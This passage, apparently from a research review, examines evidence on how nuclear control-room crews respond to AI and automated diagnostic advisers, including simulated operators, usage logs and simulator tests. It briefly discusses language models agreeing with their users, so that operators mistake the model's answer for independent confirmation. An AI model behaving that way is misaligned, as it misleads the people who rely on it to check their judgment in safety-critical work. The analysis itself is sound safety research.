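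The reply is weakest against the argument that language models tend to agree with their users. A pressure gauge shows the same value whatever the operator believes. A junior colleague may defer to a supervisor, but the supervisor knows this and can allow for it. When a language model agrees, the supervisor may take its answer as independent confirmation, even though the answer came partly from how the supervisor asked the question. Experiments with conventional alarms could not have measured this effect, because those alarms did not respond to what operators thought.

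Bye accepts that AI advisers raise some new research questions alongside the old ones about automation, which narrows the disagreement. Both sides could use the same method to analyse an error but would differ on whether existing data can supply the numbers.

### Reviews of the existing research

For *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) from Old Dominion University and INL searched the human factors literature for research that might guide the use of language models in nuclear plants. They found 41 papers and placed 21 under trustworthiness, 9 under performance, 6 under perceived risk and 5 under operator skill.

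Some results fit what Bye would expect. A meta-analysis found that an AI's performance and reliability predicted people's trust in it, as they do for older automation. Its perceived personality and reputation also predicted trust, and these have less obvious counterparts in a gauge or an alarm. People's expertise in the task and understanding of the AI predicted trust too, but their age did not.

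The findings on risk were mixed. In some studies, people in risky situations relied more on automation than on human teammates, or took longer to check it and became more accurate. In others, higher risk reduced both trust and use. It is therefore unclear whether a crew in a reactor emergency would rely on an adviser or ignore it. Yamani and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation relate to trust in language models.

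The review, which calls itself preliminary, is about trust more than reliance, so even complete answers to its questions would not supply a human error probability (HEP). Its main example also comes from outside the control room. It is a chat window attached to VIPER, a tool that helps engineers plan maintenance.

Yamani and colleagues announced two lines of experiments. One tests whether colour-coding a language model's answers by confidence changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. The other compares university students with INL employees. Neither seems to have produced published results by early December 2026. In *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, some of the same researchers have proposed measuring trust with signal detection theory.

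Research on wrong AI answers is growing in other fields. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares experiments in which people received incorrect output while answering trivia questions, choosing food, solving mazes or working on law-school admission problems. Such experiments can show which warnings or explanations change people's behaviour, but their tasks have little in common with following emergency procedures as a crew.

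NRC staff have found a related weakness in methods for function allocation, the division of work between people and machines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods published since 1983 and found that many were qualitative and descriptive. Such a method might help a designer decide that the AI should suggest a diagnosis and the crew should confirm it, but it would not predict how often the crew would confirm a wrong diagnosis.

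The NRC's current guidance on function allocation dates from 2012 but rests mainly on a 1983 report. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list that assigned inductive reasoning and judgment to people and fast, repetitive work to machines. Dickerson and colleagues note that AI now rivals people at some tasks once considered uniquely human, so this division may no longer help. They also allow that some of the older methods may not depend on the technology and may still be sound, which is close to Bye's view.

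Their review also relays a more specific criticism from an earlier report on adaptive automation, in which the machine takes over more or less of the work as conditions change, for instance when operators become overloaded. That report found NRC guidance sufficient for reviewing some aspects, such as monitoring and failure detection, but insufficient for reviewing how designers configure the system, what triggers a change and how the operators' roles shift. This criticism would mostly not apply to an adviser that always displays its diagnosis in the same way. It would apply to one that offered more advice as the crew's workload rose, and that advice would arrive when the crew had the least time to check it.

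### Are there really no data?

Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, a summary of Hildebrandt's report on HRA, makes the bluntest claim about missing evidence: "no empirical data from nuclear-domain AI evaluations exists as of April 2026." In context, the claim explains why all of Hildebrandt's numbers are illustrative. Hildebrandt worked through examples with three HRA methods, proposing changes to each, but had no measurements for quantities such as the effect of automation bias on a crew's error rate. Without that context, the sentence seems to mean that nobody had tested any AI in the nuclear industry.

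The sentence is too broad if read literally. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* reports user studies of VIPER that INL researchers ran in 2024 with experts from the utility PSEG and elsewhere in the industry. The programme for a June 2025 American Nuclear Society (ANS) conference session included an evaluation of a maintenance chatbot. These are evaluations of AI in the nuclear domain, but they concern maintenance.

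Researchers had also tested AI for reactor operation by then. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* reports two experiments, which tested whether an AI agent could deal with abnormal boron levels and whether it could write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. Neither experiment tested how operators would use the agent's output.

In July 2026, Boring and colleagues described tests of MIRACLE, a small language model adapted to search and summarise NRC documents. The tests included users' trust and automatic measures of accuracy, which did not always agree, and a model could score well on the automatic measures but still have shortcomings in use. This supports the case for testing with people, but the paper gives no figures for the disagreement and covers document search rather than control-room work.

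Hildebrandt's statement therefore accurately describes the numbers missing from HRA, and the July 2026 results do not provide them. None of these evaluations measured how often a licensed crew acts on a wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser.

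## The view that simulation and experience in use can fill the gap

Experiments with licensed crews are slow, and the errors they are meant to measure are rare. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* that an error with a probability of 0.001 may take 1,000 trials to appear once. Some researchers therefore want to simulate the operators. Another option is to introduce AI tools in less critical work first and learn from how plant staff use them.

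Much of the simulation work comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Xingyu Xiao and colleagues study a gas-cooled plant with an unusual control room, in which five people run six small reactors. A new design like this has little operating history and few experienced operators to recruit for studies, so the case for simulating operators is stronger than at an ordinary plant.

### A model of one operator

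The group's main tool is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a computer model of human thinking that psychologists have used for about three decades. It keeps facts in one memory and if-then rules in another, and has separate parts for seeing, hearing, speaking and moving the hands. Each operation takes a certain amount of time. Each fact has an activation level, which includes random noise. If the level is too low, the simulated operator fails to recall the fact in time and omits a step. If a similar but wrong fact has a high enough level, the operator recalls it instead and takes the wrong action.

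Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognitive-Mechanistic Human Reliability Analysis Framework*, modelled three short control-room tasks. They broke each task into small operations, such as hearing an alert, finding a value on a screen and pressing a button, and wrote these as ACT-R rules. Three graduate students then performed the tasks on a full-size simulator, in 5, 5 and 12 trials. The model's average times were close to the students'. For one part of a procedure, the students averaged 17.35 seconds and the model 17.39. But the students' times varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 for the model.

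The spread matters because a risk analyst wants to know how often operators run out of time. If operators had 20 seconds for this part of the procedure (an invented limit) and times followed a normal distribution, people with the students' average and spread would be too slow about 4 per cent of the time, while the simulated operator would practically never be too slow.

Simulating many runs in ACT-R takes a lot of work, so Xiao and colleagues added 40 simulated trials to their data and trained a neural network, TimeGAN, to generate more. They found that its output closely matched ACT-R's. The network therefore imitates ACT-R well, including its narrow spread, but it adds no information about operators.

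The researchers then entered the generated times into IDHEAS-ECA, an HRA method from the NRC, which combines two probabilities:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Pt is the chance of running out of time. Pc is the chance of a failure in thinking or teamwork, such as misunderstanding the situation or choosing the wrong action. The simulation supplied Pt, and the researchers worked out Pc from the method's published guidance. If a crew accepted a wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser, the error would count mainly toward Pc, which the simulated times don't affect.

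ACT-R can simulate both times and errors, but the students made too few errors on these tasks for a comparison, partly because they had to confirm each action aloud. To collect more errors, the researchers designed two further tasks that demanded instant responses, but weighing an adviser's diagnosis against the gauges is a much slower kind of judgment.

A later model by Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, draws on more people and predicts how long someone needs to find and check a value on a control-room screen. The formula adds up the time for searching the display, telling similar labels apart and moving the cursor, plus extra time for screens that are both crowded and confusing. Students and experienced operators supplied 548 usable trials. On trials not used to fit the formula, its predictions for each step were off by 3.17 seconds on average. They had a correlation of 0.664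 with the real times, so the formula accounted for a little under half of the variation between steps.

The model's errors exceeded 5 seconds at 14 of 69 steps. Xiao and colleagues suspect that people hesitated, searched again or double-checked at some of these. An operator who doubts an AI adviser would do the same things, so the model may be least accurate at the steps that matter most for analyzing AI advice. The researchers also used only successful trials, so the model cannot predict mistakes.

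### A simulated operator inside an adviser

*NuHF Claw* describes an AI adviser that contains its own simulated operator. A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant measurements. A second module uses the matching procedure to work out which screens and buttons the operator will need. ACT-R, running code written by a language model, then simulates an operator following that path and estimates how long it will take. In parallel, another language model estimates the chance of a mistake from conditions such as workload and the situation's complexity.

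A final module, the safety gate, combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate the screens. If the risk is high, the system can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

The designers replace ACT-R's narrow spread of times with a wider one from NRC guidance. With that spread, the simulated operator would miss the hypothetical 20-second limit about 31 per cent of the time. With the same average time, the estimated miss rate can therefore be near zero, 4 per cent or 31 per cent, depending on the spread. Choosing among these estimates would require timings from many real operators.

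To test the system, the researchers had three graduate students shut down a reactor on a full-scope simulator, with an incentive to work fast. (The paper later refers to six participants.) The paper says the simulated times closely matched the recorded ones, but reports no trial in which the system gave wrong advice.

The gate could let wrong advice through because it estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake but does not check the system's own diagnosis. Suppose the first network had misclassified the Palo Verde data as an ordinary trip. The other modules would have simulated an operator following the trip procedure and might well have rated the task as routine.

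When the gate asks for approval, it may be because the operator appears overloaded, and an overloaded operator is poorly placed to check a suggestion. The gate's protection depends on how often operators reject bad suggestions when asked to approve them, which nobody can determine from the design.

The risk estimates need checking too. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, experts reviewed human reliability analyses produced by language models and found that the models confused concepts from different methods, left out required steps of the task analysis and did not adequately identify human failure events.

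### Simulated crews

A language model can also play an operator without hand-written rules. In the 2025 study of synthetic data, Xiao and colleagues asked real operators to rate their workload after simulated start-ups, shutdowns and accidents, then had language models predict the ratings. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did worse than guessing the average rating every time. A small model trained on operators' ratings did much better. It accounted for 90 to 96 per cent of the variation in ratings for the three reactor operators, but only 38 per cent for the shift supervisor, whose job the researchers had described to it in a single vague sentence. Newer general models may do better without this training, but in this study the improvement came from human data.

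*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole crews during the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Three agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, played a senior, a middle-ranking and a junior member of each crew. Their prompts described what each person knew, their duties and rank, and how they tended to behave under stress. At the start of each round, the program showed the agents what the plant had done at that point in the real accident. The agents then spoke in turn, and each could read everything said so far.

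Another agent scored the transcripts on five measures, including how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often its members suppressed or ignored concerns. A run passed if it matched the historical record on every measure that applied to that accident. For Three Mile Island, 10 of 23 usable runs passed (43.5 per cent), and for Chernobyl 10 of 19 (52.6 per cent). In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 in the actual accident.

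That close match is weak evidence, because a hidden moderator agent helped produce it. After each round, the moderator checked whether any agent had departed from the historical record and, if so, sent that agent private instructions for the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents tended to find the right diagnosis much earlier than the real crew had. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the unspoken pressures on real operators. But it works from the documented history of the accident, and no such history exists for an event that has not happened yet.

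All the failed runs fell short on the same measure, the share of the crew's procedural decisions that were wrong. Its scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent for both accidents. The researchers blame the scoring agent and regard the pass rates as a lower limit on how realistic the crews were. They may be right about the crews, but the measure that did not work is the one of the five closest to a human error probability.

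Neither control room had an AI adviser, and the researchers did not add one to the simulation.

### Where the simulated behaviour comes from

Adding an adviser would raise a harder problem, because an ACT-R modeller would have to decide how strongly the simulated operator leans towards accepting its reports. Suppose the adviser reports an ordinary trip while the level in one steam generator keeps rising. If the modeller's settings lead the operator to accept the report in 20 per cent of cases, a million runs will produce a rate within about a tenth of a percentage point of 20 per cent. The margin is narrow because there are so many runs, but the 20 per cent is still the modeller's assumption.

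With a language model, nobody sets the figure directly. It comes from the model's training and the prompt, and may be too high or too low. The agents in TEAM-SimHRA found the right diagnosis too quickly. An agent might also be too easily misled, especially if it runs on the same language model as the adviser and so shares its errors.

Simulation can still produce results that its builders did not know in advance. If researchers measure how long operators take to check a gauge, a model can combine this with the pace of an accident to estimate whether a crew would have time to check the adviser's advice. Researchers could use a formula like the one in *ATIM* to compare two layouts for the adviser's panel before either is built. They could also simulate thousands of variants of an accident to find those in which wrong advice leaves the least time to recover, and then use the limited hours available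 with licensed crews to test those variants.

All of this depends on measurements of real people, some to build the model and others to test it. The Tsinghua researchers accept much of this. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that combining cognitive models with AI improves predictions but requires richer datasets and rigorous validation. *NuHF Claw* ends with a plan for long simulator campaigns with working control-room crews. The models could reduce the number of experiments with operators, but the first results on wrong advice would still have to come from people.

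### AI tools already in use

Plants could meanwhile learn from tools that staff use where a mistake would do less harm. On 20 August 2026, the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The company developed NIVA with industry bodies, and commercial plants that belong to those bodies can use it.

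NIVA started with two assistants. One answers questions in ordinary language, drawing on regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches for records of past events relevant to the user's problem and lets the user ask about them. Companies including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, had tried them for six months. A related Atomic Canyon product, announced in 2024 for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, can search a plant's own procedures and maintenance history.

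US reactors have adopted AI quickly. Nearly all of the 94 had the chance to bring it into their operations in 2026, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). "Operations" is a broad term here. NIVA's first two assistants find and explain documents but don't advise crews on the state of their reactors.

The number of plants with access to a tool is also a poor measure of how well it works or how much people use it. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article, describes results at nuclear utilities as mixed. The World Nuclear News report on NIVA gives no figures for the questions staff asked, the wrong answers they received or the corrections they made.

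Atomic Canyon is also developing a third assistant, for troubleshooting, and aimed to begin a pilot before the end of 2026. Records of its use could be more relevant to a control room than records of document searches. Someone who asks why a pump keeps tripping has to decide whether to believe the suggested cause, much as an operator has to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, though the operator usually has less time.

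### What usage logs could reveal

A usage log could record each question, the answer, any follow-up and whether the user opened the source document. Sorting the questions by type would show what people want from the tool, which may differ from what its designers intended. Rephrased questions and corrections would point to subjects on which the tool often fails. If the tool recommended actions, the plant could compare those recommendations with its work records to see how often staff did something else.

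The main advantage of logs is that they cover years. Unlike a validation test, they might show whether people check an adviser less after a long run of correct answers. If users open the source document for 60 per cent of answers in the first month and 20 per cent two years later, they may have become complacent, or they may have learned which answers need checking, which would be a sign of calibrated trust.

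To tell these apart, someone has to establish which answers were wrong. Say a tool gives 10,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and users correct 90. They have caught 30 per cent of the errors, but a manager who sees only the 90 corrections in the log could conclude that they catch nearly all of them. Experts could review a random sample of 1,000 answers, which would contain about 30 wrong ones, and count how many of those the users had caught. This would cost far less than a simulator experiment and would give a rough estimate of the share of errors users catch in that task.

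The rate would not apply to a reactor emergency, which leaves far less time for checking. The log contains no examples of the same people working while alarms are sounding and the procedure conflicts with the screen.

Putting advisers into control rooms and waiting would take too long. With the invented frequency used earlier, 0.002 tube ruptures per reactor per year, the 94 US reactors would together have one about every five years. If an adviser misdiagnosed 5 per cent of them, the whole fleet would produce one case of wrong advice during a tube rupture about once a century:

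94 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0094 per year

Disturbances that happen more often would supply cases sooner, and those cases would be worth collecting, but a log would still miss part of what happened. It would miss conversations between operators, such as when a supervisor dismisses a recommendation aloud without touching the screen. If the adviser and the crew both overlook a fault, nothing in the log marks the error. People who distrust the adviser and avoid it leave no entries, so the log overrepresents those who like it.

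### Advisers on training simulators

Training simulators could address some of these weaknesses. Instructors can stage a tube rupture whenever they want, and because they choose the fault, they know whether the adviser's diagnosis is right. If a plant ran an AI adviser during ordinary training, it could record the advice alongside the plant data and the crew's actions, as some plants already record crew training for HRA. The crews would be licensed operators working with their usual colleagues. However, they would expect something to go wrong, unlike a crew on a quiet night shift.

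AI could also help prepare the sessions. *From Checklists to Chatbots* describes language models as promising for drafting scenarios, but only as an auxiliary tool, and Xiao and colleagues suggest using their workload predictions for training. Instructors would have to watch for scenarios that all follow the same pattern, as the Palo Verde exercises did. A language model that learned from such exercises would probably repeat the pattern, and an AI adviser tested on such scenarios would look better than it is.

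## What tests of advisory systems with human operators have found

Several research groups have tested how people work with an advisory system in a simulated control room. These tests are the most direct evidence on how operators respond to an adviser's diagnosis. The nuclear tests used either a human adviser or software that predates today's AI advisers. The closest tests of a modern AI adviser used a simulated chemical plant.

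### Licensed crews in Idaho

In 2016 and 2017, three licensed crews from one US nuclear plant tried a prototype called the Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) at INL. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes both rounds of testing. The laboratory's full-scope simulator shows the control boards on large touchscreens, so the researchers could reproduce the crews' own control room and then change part of it.

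The diagnoses come from PRO-AID, a program developed at Argonne National Laboratory. It checks sensor readings against a model based on conservation laws. For example, water that enters a pipe must leave it or accumulate. If the readings don't fit the model, PRO-AID calculates which faulty components could explain the mismatch. COSS then highlights those components on a plant diagram, describes the fault and opens the matching procedure with live data beside the steps. PRO-AID relies on physics instead of learning from examples of faults, so COSS is a forerunner of today's AI advisers.

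In a 2016 test, two crews of three dealt with a fault in the system that cleans the reactor coolant and adjusts its boron content. A temperature controller failed and reduced the cooling of the letdown, the water flowing out of the reactor circuit for treatment. The water heated up until two valves closed automatically, at 135 and 138 °F, and stopped the flow. Each crew handled a version of this fault three times, using a copy of its existing analogue boards, a modern digital display and COSS. PRO-AID did not yet run live, so COSS showed a prepared diagnosis.

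The results are the operators' opinions. Ulrich and colleagues thought performance measurements from so few people would have limited validity, so an independent consultant led a discussion after each run. Measurements would have been hard to interpret anyway, because by its third run a crew had already handled a similar fault twice.

The operators liked seeing plant data inside the procedure steps and wanted help with diagnosis, but they did not want the procedure system to act on the plant without their permission. They also asked to see how PRO-AID reached its conclusions so that they could check them. When they tried the computerised procedure at the control boards, they worried that they would concentrate on it so much that they would miss other information. They had little experience with digital control systems, and their interest in more automation depended on getting used to it and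 on evidence that it was reliable.

A third crew came in August 2017, when PRO-AID was running live. With the reactor at full power, a small leak started in the letdown line. PRO-AID detected a fault within 18 seconds, whereas the plant's alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. In another scenario, a seal on a coolant pump leaked too little to set off any alarm. PRO-AID detected the leak within a few seconds, and the crew confirmed it from the pump's pressures within two minutes.

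An extra 25 minutes could be very valuable to a crew, but that figure comes from comparing PRO-AID with an alarm, not crews with and without COSS. An attentive operator might have noticed the reduced letdown flow well before the alarm, and Ulrich and colleagues report no run without COSS that would show how long this takes. PRO-AID could not locate the leak exactly or distinguish it from a blockage. The operators said the highlighted components might distract them from the most useful reading, the letdown flow.

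The same crew tried a simpler version of COSS on the turbine controls. The researchers scripted the faults in advance instead of building a working detector. If a sensor appeared to have failed, COSS replaced its reading with an estimate and displayed a message about the change. This would help if the sensor was faulty, but if COSS was wrong, the operators would lose the reading they needed to catch the mistake.

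The operators said that if COSS identified the wrong component as faulty, it could draw their attention away from the real cause. Ulrich and colleagues respond that operators can dismiss a warning, and that the display shows the suspect component beside related ones so that operators can judge for themselves. None of the scenarios tested this response by having COSS give wrong advice.

### Students choosing a procedure

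A Taiwanese experiment offers better numbers, but its participants were students. In *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*, Hsieh (謝, 2010) addressed how operators choose among a plant's many abnormal procedures. Hsieh used interviews, observation and the procedures themselves to collect the symptoms for each procedure, and wrote rules for identifying the right one. A companion paper, *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, describes the resulting expert system, which suggests likely procedures.

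*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a test in which Hsieh compared the usual way of diagnosing a fault with one that included an expert system. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had to complete training and pass a qualification test first. With the system, decisions took about 25 per cent less time and accuracy rose by about 18 per cent. The students also rated their mental workload lower.

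This is good evidence that advice can help people choose a procedure, a task on which crews at real plants can lose time. But Hsieh's abstract gives only the overall gain in accuracy, so operators may still have been less accurate in the cases where the advice was wrong.

Suppose people choose the right procedure 80 per cent of the time on their own. With an adviser they succeed 98 per cent of the time when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, and it is right in 95 per cent of cases. All these figures are invented. Their overall success rate is then:

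0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.946

The experiment would show the success rate rising from 80 to about 95 per cent overall, but falling from 80 to 30 per cent when the adviser was wrong. Such cases would be rare in an experiment whose faults came from the same list of symptoms as the adviser's rules. They might be more common in a real plant, where a failed sensor or an unexpected combination of faults could produce symptoms the rules do not cover.

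The study of American clinicians described earlier avoided this problem by reporting the effects of accurate and biased advice separately.

### A human adviser at Halden

In 2013, Massaiu and Holmgren, of the Halden project, studied Swedish operators facing complex emergencies in a simulator. They published the final results in 2017. They looked at two kinds of help, an experienced technical expert who joined the crew and a digital tool that showed the purpose of the current procedure and the plant's status in relation to it.

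The study looked closely at adaptations, meaning deliberate decisions or actions that the current procedure step did not call for. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, report that 67 per cent of the adaptations had positive consequences. They take this as confirmation that operators' engineering knowledge is important in accidents that the procedures do not fully fit, and suggest that new support systems should draw on it. The figure is not a comparison of crews with and without help, so it does not show whether the expert or the tool improved the crews' adaptations. About a third of the adaptations had no positive consequences, which is a reason for caution about any adviser that encourages crews to depart from the procedure.

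The results for the expert, who acted as a shift technical advisor, were less encouraging. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that the advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's general performance. Bye writes that this was probably because the advisor became an ordinary member of the team and the shift supervisor delegated tasks to them, which left nobody to give independent advice. The researchers also observed that an advisor had a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room, without interacting with it.

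Extra tasks would not distract software in the same way, but a language model that reads the operators' conversation could lose its independence by agreeing with them. A model that receives only plant data would be more like the advisor in the other room, but it would be less able to answer the crew's questions. The Halden observation does not show which arrangement leads to better decisions.

Bye also presents results from another Halden study, on how crews think together. In a complex accident, crews rated higher on this diagnosed the fault faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time. In a standard accident, there was almost no correlation (0.01). The crews were not assigned to good or bad teamwork, so the study does not prove that teamwork caused the faster diagnoses. It does suggest that researchers should test an adviser on whole crews in difficult accidents,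 where it could affect the result by changing how people talk to each other.

### AI recommendations in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere have tested AI recommendations in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups, each of which handled three safety-related events. The researchers designed the plant's 80 alarms to include nuisance alarms and sudden floods of alarms. The groups differed in whether colours marked alarm priority and in whether they had paper procedures, on-screen procedures or AI support.

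The AI combined two methods. The first was an influence diagram, a network that links possible faults, available actions and the cost of each outcome. It estimates the probability of each fault from the plant data and then calculates the expected utility of each action:

expected utility of an action = sum over all faults of (probability of the fault × utility of the action if that fault is present)

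The system recommended the action with the highest result. The other method was reinforcement learning, in which software learns through trial and error in a simulation. Together, the two methods gave the operator a recommended action with specific settings.

A system like this can be wrong without being defective. Suppose the flow of nitrogen into a tank is too low, and the cause is a failed controller with a probability of 90 per cent or a faulty valve with a probability of 10 per cent. Each fault has its own remedy. The correct remedy costs nothing, and the wrong one costs 100 units. The expected utilities are then:

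- controller remedy: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10
- valve remedy: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0 = −90

The system correctly recommends the controller remedy because it is more likely to be the right one. That remedy will still be wrong one time in ten, and the operator has to notice when it is.

Amazu and colleagues mainly reported how volunteers rated the support they had. On average, volunteers with paper procedures and prioritised alarms rated their procedures slightly higher than the other groups, including the group with AI, rated theirs. The groups were separate, so no volunteer compared the AI directly with paper. The researchers left the effects on performance for later analysis.

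Abbas and colleagues tested 47 participants who handled events in the simulated plant with or without the AI. The researchers recorded response times and accuracy, tracked eye movements and used a smartwatch to measure signs of stress. Participants with the AI performed significantly better and had a lower workload.

The findings on situation awareness (how well people understand what the plant is doing and will do next) are harder to interpret. The abstract reports that awareness increased in the scenarios studied, but the introduction warns that the AI may reduce awareness and lead to over-reliance. An earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reports the same increase in its abstract but has no such warning in its introduction.

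One possible explanation is that Abbas and colleagues measured awareness in two ways, by asking participants to rate their own understanding and by testing them with questions about the situation. A person with a clear recommendation on the screen may feel well informed without knowing whether the tank pressure is rising or falling. That person would do well as long as the recommendation was right, but would have trouble recognising a wrong one.

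The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict from the plant data and the participant's actions whether that person would handle the event successfully. It was correct 95.8 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people succeeded. If 90 per cent did, a model that always predicted success would be right 90 per cent of the time. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a future system could use such predictions to decide when to intervene, and could ask for permission to take over the recovery. It would then be asking someone it had predicted would fail, and that person might be in a poor position to refuse a bad plan.

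In both papers, the researchers varied the kind of support people received but not whether the AI's advice was correct. They had built the influence diagram for the study's own events, so the advice was probably right most of the time. This makes over-reliance difficult to detect, because someone who checks a correct recommendation will usually take the same action as someone who accepts it blindly. Eye tracking can show where people looked, but not whether they would have rejected a bad recommendation. The two papers also have several authors in common, used the same plant, and may share participants, so their numbers should not be added together.

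*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment with two consoles, designed by power-grid researchers. One console represents the real grid, and participants can use the other to try out solutions before carrying one out. In some trials, a machine-learning tool recommends what to do. A log of what participants try on the second console could show whether they test a recommendation before following it. Reactor crews usually have to check advice against gauges and procedures instead, and much of that checking leaves no record.

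### Tests of the software alone

Much of the published work on AI for reactor control rooms tests the software without operators, including the work on the Korean language-model agent mentioned earlier. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* concludes that the agent can execute commands and adjust operating parameters, so it can do more than advise. Whether an operator would notice a wrong setting remains untested.

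Kang and Lee's system for guiding the first response to a nuclear emergency cut the number of tasks by 95 per cent in scenario tests, according to Abbas and colleagues. A crew with fewer tasks might have more time to think, but it might also lose track of the plant because it no longer carries out the steps that kept it informed. The task count does not show which of these happens, and Kang and Lee call for rigorous checks of the system's effectiveness. PRO-AID's 18-second result is similarly limited because it does not depend on whether a crew is present.

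Cho and Lee plan to connect their diagnostic display to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. The display shows the most likely diagnosis in a yellow panel and lists the alternatives only if the operator selects the panel. When the top diagnosis is wrong, the right one may be in a list the operator has not opened. The researchers could also count how often operators open the list and check whether they do so more often when the gauges disagree with the panel.

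The French reactor company Framatome is developing two support systems for nuclear operation, the Digital Plant Companion and OAPS. OAPS uses predictions of the reactor's behaviour to help operators change its power level. According to IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2025), Framatome staff were due to speak at a meeting in May 2025 about the challenges of the Digital Plant Companion and human factors in OAPS. Engineers have validated one of the OAPS control strategies on full-scope simulators, but that tested only the algorithm. Framatome does not seem to have published a comparison of operators with and without either system.

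Chinese researchers have simulators and accident scenarios suitable for testing advisory systems. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity*, 21 graduate students worked through procedures for a tube rupture and a small loss of coolant on a full-scope simulator. The experiment measured the effect of task complexity and did not include an advisory system. The researchers caution that the students do not represent licensed crews. The test of NuHF Claw also used students.

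Halden has access to licensed operators, who are the right participants for these tests. Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim describe a simulator study in which licensed operators used HELP, a computer-based tool for following procedures at small reactors that share a control room. HELP is not an AI adviser that diagnoses faults.

### The combinations nobody has tested

The table includes only tests in which people used a diagnostic or recommending system, or worked with a human adviser.

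| Study | Adviser | Participants | Simulator and task | Comparison | Main result | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulrich and colleagues, 2016 round | COSS with a prepared diagnosis | Two licensed crews of three | Full-scope reactor simulator; loss of letdown flow | Analogue boards and a digital display | Favourable comments; no performance figures | Not tested |
| Ulrich and colleagues, 2017 round | COSS with live diagnosis; scripted turbine warnings | One licensed crew of three | Full-scope reactor simulator; small leaks and turbine faults | No run without COSS reported | Leak detected in 18 seconds, against 26 minutes for alarms | Not tested; operators raised the risk |
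| Hsieh | Rule-based expert system | 32 graduate students | Choosing an abnormal procedure | Usual diagnosis process | Decision time down 25%, accuracy up 18%, lower workload | No separate result |
| Massaiu and Holmgren | Human expert; digital procedure tool | Swedish operators | Halden simulator; complex emergencies | Crews without the expert | No general improvement from the expert; 67% of adaptations had positive consequences | No separate result |
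| Amazu and colleagues | Influence diagram with reinforcement learning | 92 volunteers | Simulated formaldehyde plant; three events | Paper and screen procedures | Slightly higher ratings for paper with prioritised alarms | Not varied |
| Abbas and colleagues | Influence diagram with reinforcement learning | 47 participants | Simulated formaldehyde plant; several events | No AI | Better performance, lower workload, unclear effect on awareness | Not varied |

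The Idaho crews came closest to real conditions, with licensed operators and a full-scope simulator, but their advisory system did not use machine learning and never gave them a wrong diagnosis. The Turin and Dublin participants used a system with machine learning, but they were not a reactor crew, and the researchers did not deliberately make its advice wrong. None of the six tests used a language model.

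No published study seems to have tested a licensed crew in a realistic accident with a modern AI adviser set up to give wrong advice. Nor does any seem to have compared licensed crews with and without a machine-learning adviser during an accident, even when the advice was always correct. Nobody has reported how operators use a language model's diagnosis while a simulated plant is malfunctioning. Licensed crews have received faulty information from software in experiments on computerised procedures, but they do not seem to have been tested with a wrong diagnosis from an adviser of any kind.

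These gaps could bias a risk assessment in the adviser's favour. An analyst could use the results from Taiwan and from the chemical plant to argue for a lower human error probability (HEP) when the advice is correct, although most of the evidence comes from people who have never run a reactor. The same studies give no figure for how much the HEP rises when the advice is wrong, so an analyst who included only the measured effects would count the adviser's benefit and leave out its main risk.

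## Whether findings on conventional automation apply to AI advice

An analyst who needed a figure today for how often crews accept a wrong AI diagnosis would have to take it from research on older automation. That figure should be roughly correct if Bye is right that the operator's role matters more than the software, but it could be much too low if language models mislead people in new ways. Specialists also still disagree about how much of the older research applies to reactor crews.

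### Wrong ticks and wrong crosses

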